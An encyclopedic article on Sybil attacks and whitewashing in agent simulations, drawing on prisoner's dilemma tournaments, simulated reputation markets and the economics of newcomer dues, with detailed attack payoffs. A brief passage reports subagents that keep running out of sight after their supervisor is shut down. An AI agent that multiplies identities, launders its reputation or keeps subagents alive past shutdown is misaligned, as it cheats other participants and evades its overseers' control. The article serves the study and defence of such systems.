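# Identity, copying and Sybil rules in simulated agent societies

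## Agents, identities and the rules that count them

A simulated agent society is a computer model in which many software agents act in a shared environment over repeated rounds, under common rules. The rules assign votes, shares of a resource, reputations and punishments to identities, which are the names or accounts that count under the rules. One agent may be able to hold several identities, or to drop one and take another. In a Sybil attack, one party tries to gain influence or resources by running several identities that others take for separate participants. In whitewashing, a party abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Both terms come from research on peer-to-peer networks in the early 2000s.

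Older simulated societies ran on simple programs. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) recounts that researchers have long used them to study how large social and economic patterns arise from local interactions between different kinds of agents. Many newer ones run on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such an agent reads a description of its situation in ordinary language, keeps a history of earlier events, exchanges messages with other agents and chooses its next action, according to *The Energy Society* (2026). *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) surveys several examples. Park and colleagues built a small town whose inhabitants showed plausibly human social behaviour. Altera ran up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft and observed specialised roles, taxation and the spread of a religion. Piatti and colleagues tested whether agents could share a common resource, and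 the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) lists rules among the properties that make a population of agents a society. Rules determine which actions an agent may take, what information it can see, how conflicts are resolved and what happens after a violation. An open network of agents that nothing binds together is not a society under this definition, however often the agents interact. Rules also strongly affect a simulation's results. The main experiment in *Artificial Institutions* changed only a market's rules of exchange, keeping the agents and payoffs the same, and outcomes shifted by amounts comparable to large differences between model families. A researcher who intends "one vote per agent" but unknowingly implements a different rule may therefore get results that describe a different society.

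### Agent, identity and accountable party

The word "agent" often covers three things that can be separate. One is the running agent, a program with its own memory of what has happened so far. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this an instance. One specification can produce many instances, and each behaves as a distinct entity.

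An identity is whatever the society's records list, such as a username, a row in a table or a cryptographic key. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) defines it as an abstract representation that persists from one communication to the next, and points out that a computer on a network has access to distant machines only through such representations. Similarly, voting code that works through a list of names in a simulation has no access to whatever runs behind each name.

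The accountable party is the person, organisation or original agent that answers for what an identity does. Reid and colleagues use "principal" for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. A closed simulation may have no separate human behind each agent, in which case the nearest equivalent is the agent that made the others.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, shows how much the counts can differ. It is a live website, not a simulation, but it had the same kind of rules, with accounts that posted, voted and built up a score called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, a security company that found the site's database open to anyone, reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop, and the site could not check whether an account belonged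 to an AI or to a person with a script. The site therefore had 1.5 million identities, about 17,000 accountable parties and an unknown number of running agents. Reid and colleagues treat the case as some evidence of identity fabrication. The ratio alone doesn't prove an attack, since an owner might run 88 agents openly, but it means the number of accounts was a very poor guide to the number of parties taking part.

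### How identities change, and which rules depend on them

An agent, or whoever runs it, can change the set of running agents or the list of registered names in five ways. It can register, which adds a name to the list. It can copy itself, which starts a second instance with the same program or model and possibly the same memory. It can spawn a subagent, which is an agent it starts to do part of its work. It can leave, and it can return under the old name or a new one.

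Copying and spawning change how many agents are running, but they affect a vote only if the new agent gets its own name. Registering changes only the list of names, so one agent can hold six identities without copying itself. Agents can also outnumber identities. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running, out of sight, after an operator has shut down the supervisor that spawned them. An agent and all the copies and subagents descended from it form a lineage, and a society could in principle apply its rules to lineages instead of names.

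Most of the rules that matter here are simple. A vote counts names, an equal division of resources divides by the number of names, and a sanction such as a fine or a ban attaches to a name. A reputation system is a little more complex, since it turns records of past conduct into a score that others use when choosing partners. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, describes a simple version in which each piece of feedback counts +1 or −1 and an identity's reputation is the sum.

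Even that version is open to both exploits. If a new identity starts at 0, it outranks every identity with a negative score, and an agent at −4 gains four points by starting again. An agent with spare identities can also use them to praise itself. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with one agent that holds four identities, three of which report good dealings with the fourth. With one report from each, the fourth has a score of +3 before it has dealt with anybody else.

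### Where the two names come from

Douceur, at Microsoft Research, was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store and process data for one another. Such a system may protect a file by keeping copies on several machines, assuming that they will not all fail or cheat together. If one machine has registered under several names, it may receive every copy, leaving the file unprotected. Douceur named the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. His main argument was that a large system cannot in practice prevent it without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. He thanked Brian Zill for suggesting the term and cited *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

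To "whitewash" literally means to cover stains with cheap white paint. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, May 2004) contains an early use of the word for identities, applying it to users who keep switching identities at no cost. A companion paper (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) describes whitewashers as users who leave and rejoin with new identities to avoid reputational penalties. The problem predates the term, and Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, credit Friedman and Resnick with the first study of "cheap pseudonyms", names that cost little or nothing to replace. Some papers call whitewashing "re-entry".

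Feldman and Chuang also consider the simplest form of whitewashing, in which a player always cheats and changes identity after every interaction. This player faces tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates with strangers and afterwards repays each partner in kind. Because the whitewasher is always a stranger, tit-for-tat always cooperates with it. With free identities and the payoffs in their example, the whitewasher earns 5 points a round, while two tit-for-tat players would earn 3 each against each other.

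Secure logins don't stop either exploit, because neither involves impersonation. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* gives the example of a buyer dealing with an account called seller1. Authentication assures the buyer that it has reached the agent behind seller1, but doesn't reveal that the same agent also trades as seller2. The agent may offer the same product through both accounts to improve its chance of a sale.

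Collusion differs from a Sybil attack, though the two can look identical in a voting record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists collusion as a separate threat, in which a group of actors inflate one another's reputations. Six agents that agree to vote together cast only the six votes the designer meant them to have, while one agent voting under six names casts five more than the designer intended.

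### "Per agent" and "per identity"

Both exploits are cases of what AI researchers call specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designer wanted. In one example, designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

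A designer who wants one vote per agent will usually write code that gives each identity a vote. The result is the same as long as every agent has exactly one identity and keeps it. An agent violates the first condition in a Sybil attack, by holding several identities at once, and the second in whitewashing, by replacing its identity with a new one. Such finds that the trust and reputation models in his field depend on the second condition, because they are built on the assumption that old ratings and future conduct belong to the same agent.

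Designers rarely write such assumptions down. More often, the assumptions never occurred to anyone, as Krakovna and colleagues remark of details in specifications generally. Among people in a room, the assumption holds without a rule to enforce it, because each person has one body that the others can see. A software agent has no body to count, and it may need only one line of code to take a second name.

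Calling this gaming does not imply malice. The voting code may run exactly as written, in a society with no rule against second names. Whether the result is a fault depends on what the simulation is for. Krakovna and colleagues note that a loophole can be a good sign to someone testing how well an algorithm pursues its objective, but a problem to someone who wants the blocks stacked. Similarly, researchers studying agents' ingenuity might welcome a Sybil attack, while those studying how majorities form would have to discard the run.

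### Twenty agents and 100 units

Suppose that twenty agents divide 100 units equally each round and settle questions by majority vote. With one identity each, every agent gets 5 units and one vote in twenty. Now one of them registers *k* extra identities. The list grows to 20 + *k* names, of which 1 + *k* belong to that agent, so its share of both the units and the votes is

(1 + *k*) / (20 + *k*).

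| Extra identities (*k*) | Names on the list | Units to the agent | Units to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 21 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 39 | 51.3 | 2.6 |

Five extra names raise the agent's income from 5 units to 24. The 19 units it gains come from the other nineteen agents, who lose one each. Nineteen extra names give it 20 names out of 39, enough to carry any motion alone. Eighteen would give it 19 out of 38, exactly half. In a society of *n* agents, the agent needs *n* − 1 extra names to have a majority by itself. It needs far fewer in a close vote. If the other agents split ten to nine against a motion, the agent's own vote produces a tie and one extra name wins it.

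The gain from each extra name falls from about 4.5 units for the first to about 1.2 for the twentieth, but while names are free, even the twentieth is worth registering. The other agents have the same incentive. If all twenty register five extra names each, the list grows to 120 names and each agent receives 5 units, the same as when each had one name. If one agent keeps a single name while the other nineteen hold six each, it receives 100/115, or about 0.87 units. These figures follow from the rule alone. In actual tournaments and simulated markets, the earnings from extra identities have depended on many other factors.

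Whitewashing works in the same society without increasing the number of names. Say the society catches one agent cheating and bars its identity for good. The remaining nineteen now get about 5.3 units each and the cheat gets nothing. Then the cheat registers under a new name, the list returns to twenty, and it again gets a full share of 5 units and a vote. The permanent ban lasted only until the agent came back. If it missed *d* rounds, it lost 5*d* units, and it still gained overall if the cheating brought in more than that. With instant registration, *d* is zero. A Sybil attack makes the list grow, but whitewashing never makes it longer than it was at the start, so counting names would not expose it.

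Designers have responded in four ways. They can require newcomers to pay a fee, post a stake that they lose if they break the rules, or accept dues, a period of worse treatment before others trust them. They can tie every identity to an accountable party, so that the rules can treat names with the same owner as one. They can write Sybil-proof rules, under which no participant gains by using more than one identity. Or they can judge identities by their behaviour, looking for accounts that act as if a single party were running them.

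## What extra identities have gained in tournaments, digital evolution and simulated markets

In July 2004 and April 2005, researchers re-ran Robert Axelrod's two well-known computer tournaments, which he had described in a 1984 book, under rules that let one entrant submit many programs. *The Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the organisers' own book, presents the new events as an anniversary celebration. The new tournaments give an unusually direct measure of how much an entrant gains from extra entries.

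### The prisoner's dilemma competitions

The programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A game lasted about 200 rounds. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself, and the highest total won. Axelrod had allowed one entry per researcher, and tit-for-tat won both of his tournaments. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that the new rules explicitly invited multiple entries. Some leagues also had noise, a small chance that a move would be reversed.

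Rogers and his colleagues at the University of Southampton entered teams of one leader and many helpers. When a helper met its leader, it cooperated in every round while the leader defected, so the leader collected 5 points a round. When a helper met an outsider, it always defected, which held a sensible opponent to about 1 point a round. Only the best single program won the tournament, so the helpers' low scores did not hurt the team's chances.

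Over 200 rounds, one helper gives its leader about 1,000 points and each outsider about 200. Each additional helper raises the leader's score relative to every outsider's by about 800 points, regardless of how the leader plays against everyone else. For comparison, two programs that cooperate throughout a game each earn 600 points.

The rules allowed no outside communication, as Lewis (2004) noted in the university's announcement, so the programs had to recognise one another by their opening moves. Each team member opened with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections and checked whether its opponent did the same. A short sequence risked a false match with an outsider. A long one used up rounds and, in a noisy league, was more likely to contain an error. If the sequence has *L* moves and each move goes wrong with probability γ, two team members recognise each other with probability

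(1 − γ)^(2*L*),

because both must play all *L* moves correctly. With one error in ten moves and a sequence of three, the result is only 0.53. The team raised it to 0.89 with an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications that adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair it. The coded sequence took 15 moves and survived up to three errors.

In the team's own noisy experiments, the leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders. Without helpers, tit-for-tat finished sixth among the eighteen test programs. When the team added a leader and two helpers, who made up a seventh of the enlarged field, one of the three won 86% of the tournaments. With four helpers, a member of the group won 96%.

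The 2004 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition had no limit on entries. Southampton submitted four teams of 28, or 112 of the 223 programs, and its winning leader scored 13% more than the best competing program. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Slany and Kienreich) gives the scores for the league without noise, where the gap was about 16%. Southampton took the first three places in that league with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, and the next program had 100,611.

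The organisers had invited multiple entries, and Southampton entered its programs openly, without deceiving anyone. It exploited a rule that scored each program individually, even though 27 programs in each team were working to raise the score of the 28th.

Slany and Kienreich, who worked in Graz, tried to enter a much larger team, an "Emperor" with 11,110 numbered clones, but the organisers admitted only one of the clones. They estimated that 10,000 more clones would have raised their best program's score to about 10.1 million points, against 2.1 million for Southampton's leader. They added up expected scores instead of running the enlarged tournament, but the estimate follows directly from the 1,000 points a helper gives its leader and the 200 it gives an outsider.

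They also worked out how many helpers a poor leader needs. Suppose that helpers make up *m* of the *n* programs in a tournament. Against ordinary opponents, the best outsider averages *A* points a round and the leader averages only *B*. The leader still wins if

*m* > *n* (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *B* + 4),

where 4 is the difference between the 5 points a helper gives its leader and the 1 point it gives an outsider. If *A* is 2.6 and *B* is 2.5, helpers need to exceed about 2.4% of the field. In a tournament of 223 programs, that means six.

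Another of their entries did involve deception. They invented a student in Timişoara called Constantin Ionescu, opened a free Romanian email account for him and put deliberate mistakes in his message to make it look authentic. His programs cooperated with theirs, and the organisers apparently never noticed. Unlike Southampton's open teams, this was a full Sybil attack, because the organisers took him for a separate entrant. It brought little benefit in 2004, when the organisers admitted only one copy of the helper, but Ionescu's leader came fifth in the noise-free league in 2005.

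### Caps and single-entry leagues

The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs for 2005. Many more entrants submitted teams than before. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise, and Southampton won the noisy league again, beating the runner-up by 5%.

*An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) measured how much the helpers had contributed to the result of the noisy league. The league had 165 programs from 36 entrants. Of these entrants, 29 submitted one program each, and three each submitted a leader with 19 helpers. Southampton's leader averaged 433.8 points a game, and another team's leader averaged 414.1. Au's best program came third with 408.0.

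Au then recalculated the averages as if some of the helpers had never taken part. Each time he removed one helper from each of the three teams, his own program gained about 3.9 points a game and Southampton's leader gained 0.33. After nine removals per team, his program was in first place. He had an obvious interest in this result, but the method is sound. The programs started each game afresh, so deleting one program's games does not change how the others would have played. By his figures, a cap of 11 programs per team would have been low enough to keep the teams out of first place, but a cap of 20 was not.

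Au had submitted 20 programs himself, including nine versions of his main strategy. They cooperated with outsiders, and when he removed them from the calculation, most other programs' scores fell. Holding many entries therefore does not produce the Southampton effect unless the entries also treat their own side and outsiders differently.

A separate league in 2005 allowed one program per entrant. Slany and Kienreich came second, 1.2% behind a program called APavlov, and looked for hidden helpers. Three programs had scored lower than one that moved at random. Two of these had kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected against them, but they had done the same with Slany and Kienreich's program, with which they had no arrangement. The researchers concluded that the apparent collusion was probably accidental, with the leading programs' attempts to repair cooperation triggering a weakness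 in the other two. Enforcing the one-entry rule required knowing who had entered each program, which could not be determined from the moves alone.

### Digital evolution: when high scorers leave more copies

In digital evolution, programs compete in a population and the successful ones leave more copies. One proposed fix for the tournaments used this idea, because helpers that sacrifice themselves should score badly and die out, leaving their leader with nobody to exploit. Rogers and colleagues tested an "ecological" version that repeatedly picked two programs at random and copied the higher scorer into the next generation, until one program had taken over. They also tested two elimination formats, one that removed the program with the lowest total score over all tournaments so far and one that removed the lowest scorer in the latest tournament.

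The table gives the percentage of competitions that a team member won. Each competition started with eighteen outside programs, and one move in ten went wrong.

| Format | Team of two | Team of three | Team of four | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tournament | 48 | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| Ecological | 61 | 77 | 88 | 94 |
| Remove lowest total | 77 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Remove lowest latest score | 46 | 49 | 51 | 55 |

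Copying programs according to their scores barely hurt the larger teams and helped the smallest one. Removing the program with the lowest total made matters worse because, contrary to expectation, helpers do not finish near the bottom of a noisy tournament. Ordinary programs keep falling into mutual retaliation after accidental defections, while helpers that recognise each other ignore the accidents and go on cooperating. In a team of five, each helper averaged about 2.29 points a round, ahead of the best outsider at 2.22. The elimination rule therefore removed outsiders, and the team's share of the remaining programs grew.

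The last format reduced the team's success, but largely because it made each removal depend on a single noisy tournament. Even then, the most successful outsider won only 20% of the competitions against a team of five. An earlier study by Baranski and colleagues found all three formats moderately effective when there was no noise. Whether selection removes helpers depends on how much they lose by their sacrifice compared with how much everyone else loses.

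### A market with free accounts

Simulated markets, unlike the tournaments, have reputation systems meant to protect participants from cheats. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) built a simulated market to test whether sellers could defeat five such systems using only ordinary sales and new accounts.

The market had 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was always honest, one cheated at random half the time, and one carried out the attack under test. Each simulation ran for 1,000 days. The market offered 1,000 products, and an honest seller could supply at most ten of them. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, so buyers could choose between sellers only by how much they trusted them. A buyer paid at once and learned 14 days later whether the seller had been honest.

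An honest seller kept 25% of the price after paying for the goods. A cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price, earning four times as much as an honest seller at the same price. Kerr and Cohen replaced some buyers and honest sellers every 100 days. The attackers stayed throughout and could open accounts at any time, at no cost.

Each simulation used one of five reputation systems. Under Tran and Cohen's, a buyer learns only from its own purchases. The Beta Reputation System combines the experience of all buyers. It estimates the chance that a seller will be honest as

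(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *d* + 2),

where *h* is the number of honest sales on record and *d* the number of dishonest ones. A new account scores 0.5. An account with ten dishonest sales and no honest ones scores 0.08, and its owner can get back to 0.5 by opening another.

TRAVOS uses the same kind of estimate, but its buyers rely on their own experience when they have enough of it. Otherwise they ask other buyers and discount reports from those who have been inaccurate before. Buyers in Yu and Singh's system also turn to others when their own experience falls short, and the system distinguishes a lack of evidence about a seller from evidence of dishonesty.

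Kerr (2007), in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, describes the trust units in the fifth system, Basic Trunits, as something a seller possesses, rather like money, and the system does not use them to predict behaviour. A seller needs enough units to cover each sale, and the market operator holds them until the buyer reports back. The operator then returns them with a few more if the seller was honest, and keeps them if the seller cheated. The units work much like a stake, except that new sellers receive their first ones free.

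Before testing the attacks, Kerr and Cohen checked whether the systems could cope with sellers who cheated at random. Under four systems, random cheats earned less than honest sellers: 58% of an honest seller's profit under TRAVOS, 63% under Beta, 82% under Yu and Singh's system and nothing under Basic Trunits. Under Tran and Cohen's system they earned 122%, so cheating was already more profitable than honesty.

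### Proliferation: many accounts, honest goods

In the simplest attack, the seller delivered honestly but used extra accounts. When sellers tie for the highest rating, a buyer usually picks one of them at random. A seller who offers the same product through *k* accounts, against *r* equally rated rivals with one account each, therefore wins the sale with probability *k* / (*k* + *r*). Against one rival, one account gives a 50% chance and nine accounts give 90%. The arithmetic is the same as for the twenty agents sharing 100 units.

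Kerr and Cohen named this attack proliferation, after the marketing practice of filling shelves with more products to win more sales. They believed it was new to research on trust systems. Sellers who used it earned between 307% and 521% of an honest seller's profit. They delivered every order and had the same costs as everyone else, so their share of sales was identical to their share of profit, and the gain came entirely from the additional accounts.

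The proliferation attack worked best against Basic Trunits, the system that had stopped random cheats completely. This is probably because Basic Trunits treats every seller with enough units for a sale as equally trustworthy. Kerr's thesis describes this as a strength because it is fair to newcomers, but it also produces many ties, which favor a seller with many accounts. Kerr and Cohen do not report how many accounts each attacker opened, so the effect of each additional account cannot be determined from their results.

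Multiple accounts can also protect a seller who does cheat. If a dishonest seller makes nine of the ten offers for a product, a buyer choosing at random has a 90% chance of being cheated instead of discovering the honest seller. A cheated buyer learns to avoid the account that made the offer, but the seller was going to abandon it anyway. Kerr and Cohen call this effect "countermeasures" because it interferes with the learning that trust systems depend on.

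### Re-entry and the combined attack

Kerr and Cohen tested a version of whitewashing they call re-entry, in which sellers cheated on every sale. The sellers' profits ranged from 229% of the honest level under Beta to 5,573% under Tran and Cohen's system, the largest gain from any single attack.

Because cheats kept the whole price, their profits relative to honest sellers were exactly four times their relative sales. Under Beta, re-entering sellers sold only 57% as much as honest ones but earned more than twice the profit. Honesty would have been more profitable in this market only if a system had pushed cheats' sales below 25% of the honest level, and none of the five systems came close.

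Two other attacks also exploited delays and gaps in the record. In the "reputation lag" attack, a seller was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then changed accounts before most complaints could take effect. In the "value imbalance" attack, which needs no new identity, a seller built up a good record on cheap items and cheated on expensive ones.

The table shows an attacker's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's over the last 500 days. The final column is for sellers who simultaneously ran every attack except proliferation, using different accounts for each.

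| Reputation system | Random cheating | Proliferation | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | All except proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 332 | 139 | 5,573 | 146 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 307 | 59 | 229 | 126 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 318 | 74 | 310 | 225 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 492 | 270 | 263 | 200 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 521 | 101 | 292 | 35 | 578 |

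Kerr and Cohen ran the combined attack to answer the objection that a market operator might stay safe by keeping its system secret, since an attack that defeats one system may fail against another. Secrecy did not help when accounts were free. A seller could try everything in parallel, because an account that buyers avoided stopped selling but cost nothing to keep, while the successful accounts brought in the profit. Kerr and Cohen left out proliferation because it was so effective alone that including it would have made the combined result meaningless.

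The very large percentages compare attackers with honest sellers in the same market, who had lost many of their customers to the attackers. Under Tran and Cohen's system, re-entering sellers made about 93% of the two groups' combined sales. The 5,573% figure is so high partly because its denominator, the honest sellers' result, is small.

Only part of the gain from re-entry came from changing names, because re-entering sellers also advertised every product in the market, including those they could not supply, while honest sellers offered ten at most. Proliferation shows the value of extra identities more clearly, because those attackers delivered real goods at ordinary prices.

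### Why honest reviews did not help

Researchers studying trust systems at the time were very concerned about false reviews. In the systems that use reviews, Kerr and Cohen had every buyer report truthfully and see every other buyer's reports, but the attacks still worked.

The reviews were accurate, but they described accounts rather than the sellers running them. By the time buyers had warned one another about a re-entering seller, it was trading under a new name with no reviews, which the systems ranked above a name with a bad record. In a proliferation attack, every buyer received what it had paid for, so additional truthful reviews would only have confirmed that all nine accounts were reliable.

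Reviews did help against reputation lag. Under Beta and TRAVOS, the attack succeeded the first time and then lost its effectiveness, apparently partly because buyers had found sellers they trusted and preferred them to unknown newcomers.

TRAVOS's precautions against lying made it less effective here. It did worse than Beta, which in this test accepted every review at face value, against all four attacks aimed at buyers' trust: reputation lag, re-entry, value imbalance and the combination. Kerr and Cohen suggest two reasons. TRAVOS buyers gave a reviewer's reports little weight until it had proved reliable, which delayed useful warnings. They also stopped listening to others once they had enough experience of a seller, so they had to discover for themselves that it had begun to cheat. TRAVOS might well do better than Beta in a market with many false reviews.

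### Limits of the market results

Kerr and Cohen scripted the attackers' strategies and chose settings, such as 45 honest days and 15 dishonest ones, because they seemed reasonable. They did not tune these settings, so better ones might have earned more. The results show that the attacks were available, but not whether an agent would find them unaided. Kerr and Cohen write that their method gives only "existential evidence", meaning that a successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a system may still be unsafe if an attack fails.

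They also report only one example run for each combination of system and attack, and say that results varied little between runs without giving a measure of the variation. The missing measure hardly matters for a figure like 521%, but 101% for reputation lag under Basic Trunits is too close to 100% to support any conclusion.

A third of the sellers were running the attack and another third were cheating at random, so honest sellers were a minority. Kerr and Cohen defend this mix by arguing that successful cheating would attract imitators, and that a system designed to stop cheating should not collapse when cheating is common. That is a fair argument about robustness, but it doesn't tell us how much a single attacker would earn among hundreds of honest sellers. They planned to test other mixtures later.

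Other features of the market, mostly unrelated to reputation, also helped attackers. Accounts were free, sellers had unlimited stock, and nobody checked whether a seller could supply what it advertised. The simulation also had no check for accounts with a common owner. Kerr and Cohen knew of no trust system that had one, and they doubted that such a system could easily tell an attacker's honest-looking offers from other sellers' offers.

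### Later tests

Later work separated the effect of new identities from the effect of cheating under a single one. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White studied a "con-man" agent that never changes identity and rebuilds trust through good behaviour after every betrayal. They proved that this agent can exploit Yu and Singh's system indefinitely if it knows the system's settings. It can exploit systems based on the beta distribution, such as Beta and TRAVOS, without knowing their settings.

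Under the Beta formula, a seller with *d* dishonest sales needs at least 4*d* + 3 honest ones to keep a score of at least 0.8. Each further act of cheating requires four more honest sales, no matter how often the seller has already cheated. A seller with only one account could therefore have made some of the profit in Kerr and Cohen's combined attack.

The same paper analyses an alternative called AER, in which each betrayal makes trust harder to rebuild. A con-man cannot exploit it indefinitely with a fixed pattern of behaviour. But the growing penalty depends on the record of past betrayals, so a con-man who can start a new record escapes it. Fixing one weakness this way may therefore make whitewashing more attractive.

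In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave the false identities to buyers instead of sellers. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, competed for half the trade in a simulated market. Attackers praised the dishonest seller and criticised the honest one. In the whitewashing test, they controlled 6 of the 20 buyer accounts, and each attacker replaced its account after every rating. In the Sybil test, they controlled 14 of the 20. A third test combined the Sybil majority with account replacement after every rating.

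The score in the table is 1 if honest buyers always chose the honest large seller and −1 if they always chose the dishonest one. Each score is an average over 50 runs. Besides Beta and TRAVOS, the table includes iCLUB, which groups buyers with similar ratings, and Personalized, which compares each reviewer's ratings with the buyer's own and with the majority's.

| Trust system | Whitewashing | Sybil | Both |
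|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.98 | 0.66 | −1.00 |
| Personalized | 0.99 | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| TRAVOS, then Beta | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Personalized, then iCLUB | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

TRAVOS and Personalized resisted each exploit separately but failed completely against the two combined. Both systems need a history of ratings before they can give a reviewer a very low trust score. An account that disappears after one rating loses only a little trust, so a majority of such accounts can still outvote the honest buyers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, honest reviewers have a trust score of 0.6 and attackers 0.4. With 6 honest reviewers and 14 attackers, each giving one rating, an honest seller ends up with a reputation of 0.41 and a dishonest one with 0.59.

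The last two rows show a repair that discards every reviewer whose trust score is below 0.5 and then applies a second system to the remaining ratings. A small difference in trust is enough to exclude a reviewer completely, so the number of attackers no longer matters. Three of four such combinations resisted all six attacks in the study.

The exception was TRAVOS followed by Beta, which scored −0.57 against a majority of attackers who gave fair ratings first and unfair ones later. Their early fair ratings had lifted most of them just above the filter's threshold of 0.5, so it let them through. All the attackers followed fixed scripts, but one that knew the threshold could aim to stay above it. The repair also does not address proliferation, because each seller in this market had a single account and every false identity belonged to a reviewer.

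## The case for making newcomers pay

Whitewashing was profitable in Kerr and Cohen's market because a new account was free and buyers usually preferred it to an old one with a bad record. A designer can change both without finding out who runs which account, by keeping registration open to everybody but requiring dues, a fee or a stake from each new identity. A cheat then bears this burden with every change of name, rather than just once as an honest agent does.

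This approach is attractive because it preserves anonymity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function if members had to reveal who they were. They also illustrate the harm free names can do with a group for parents of premature babies, where a girl who called herself Kim deceived some 400 members for months. After the discovery, many parents stopped posting, a coordinator began checking that members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. Friedman and Resnick conclude that a society with free names can avoid almost none of this suspicion, although in many societies it need not do much harm.

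### Why punishing known cheats is not enough

In their model, a fixed number of players meet in random pairs each period and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 unit each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, it gets 2 and its partner loses 1. At the end of each period a fraction α of the players, called the turnover, leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so the average player stays for 1/α periods. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but any player can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell that player from a real newcomer.

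Each defection lowers the total payoff by 1 unit. The average payoff per player per period is therefore 1 minus the share of moves that are defections, which gives 1 if everybody always cooperates and 0 if everybody always defects.

With permanent names, a mild rule sustains cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who obeyed the rule in the previous period, and defect for one period against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 1 unit, then loses 2 units to punishment in the next period if it is still in the game. If a share α of players leaves each period, the expected loss is 2(1 − α). Cheating brings no expected gain as long as that loss is at least 1, so the rule works unless more than half the players leave every period.

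Punishment fails when new names are free, because a cheat can take one before it is punished. Its next partner then cooperates with it as a newcomer, so it can cheat again every period.

Under collective punishment, a defector cannot escape by taking a new name. Everyone cooperates until one player defects, and from then on everyone defects, whatever name the other player uses. In theory, this threat sustains full cooperation, and newcomers are treated as well as everyone else.

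However, a single mistake under this rule ends cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a backgammon player whose connection drops in a losing game, which looks to the opponent like bad sportsmanship. If players make the wrong move with any probability above zero, the long-run average payoff is 0. A malicious player could also cause this collapse on purpose, and Friedman and Resnick think somebody would probably do so for fun.

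A more forgiving version, in which everybody defects for a limited time and then cooperates again, fails in large populations. With 1,000 players and one wrong move in a hundred, about ten mistakes occur per period, and the chance of a period without any is about one in 23,000. The players would be punishing one another nearly all the time. The threat would deter nobody, since the punishment would come whether or not a particular player cheated.

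### How dues restore cooperation

Friedman and Resnick's solution is a convention they call "paying your dues". Two established players cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, and a random signal that everyone can see determines whether the established player defects in that period. If a player breaks these rules, everyone defects against that player's current name, so the player's best option is to start again as a newcomer and pay dues a second time.

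Dues have to be just large enough to make this unattractive. Suppose that turnover is 0.1. Cheating gains 1 unit now, and the cheat is still present in the next period with probability 0.9. If that is a period for collecting dues, the cheat loses 2 units by being a newcomer when it meets an established player, which happens nine times in ten. When it meets another newcomer it loses 1 unit, because with its old name it could have collected dues itself. The average loss is 1.9 units. Established players must therefore collect dues with a probability *q* for which 0.9 × 1.9 × *q* = 1, or about 0.585. For any turnover,

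*q* = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

These dues are the only deliberate defections left. A randomly chosen player is an established player facing a newcomer with probability α(1 − α), so the share of defections is α(1 − α)*q*, which simplifies to α/(2 − α). If mistakes are very rare, the average payoff is

1 − α/(2 − α).

| Turnover (α) | Average stay in periods | Probability of collecting dues (*q*) | Average payoff |
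|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.974 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.947 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.857 |

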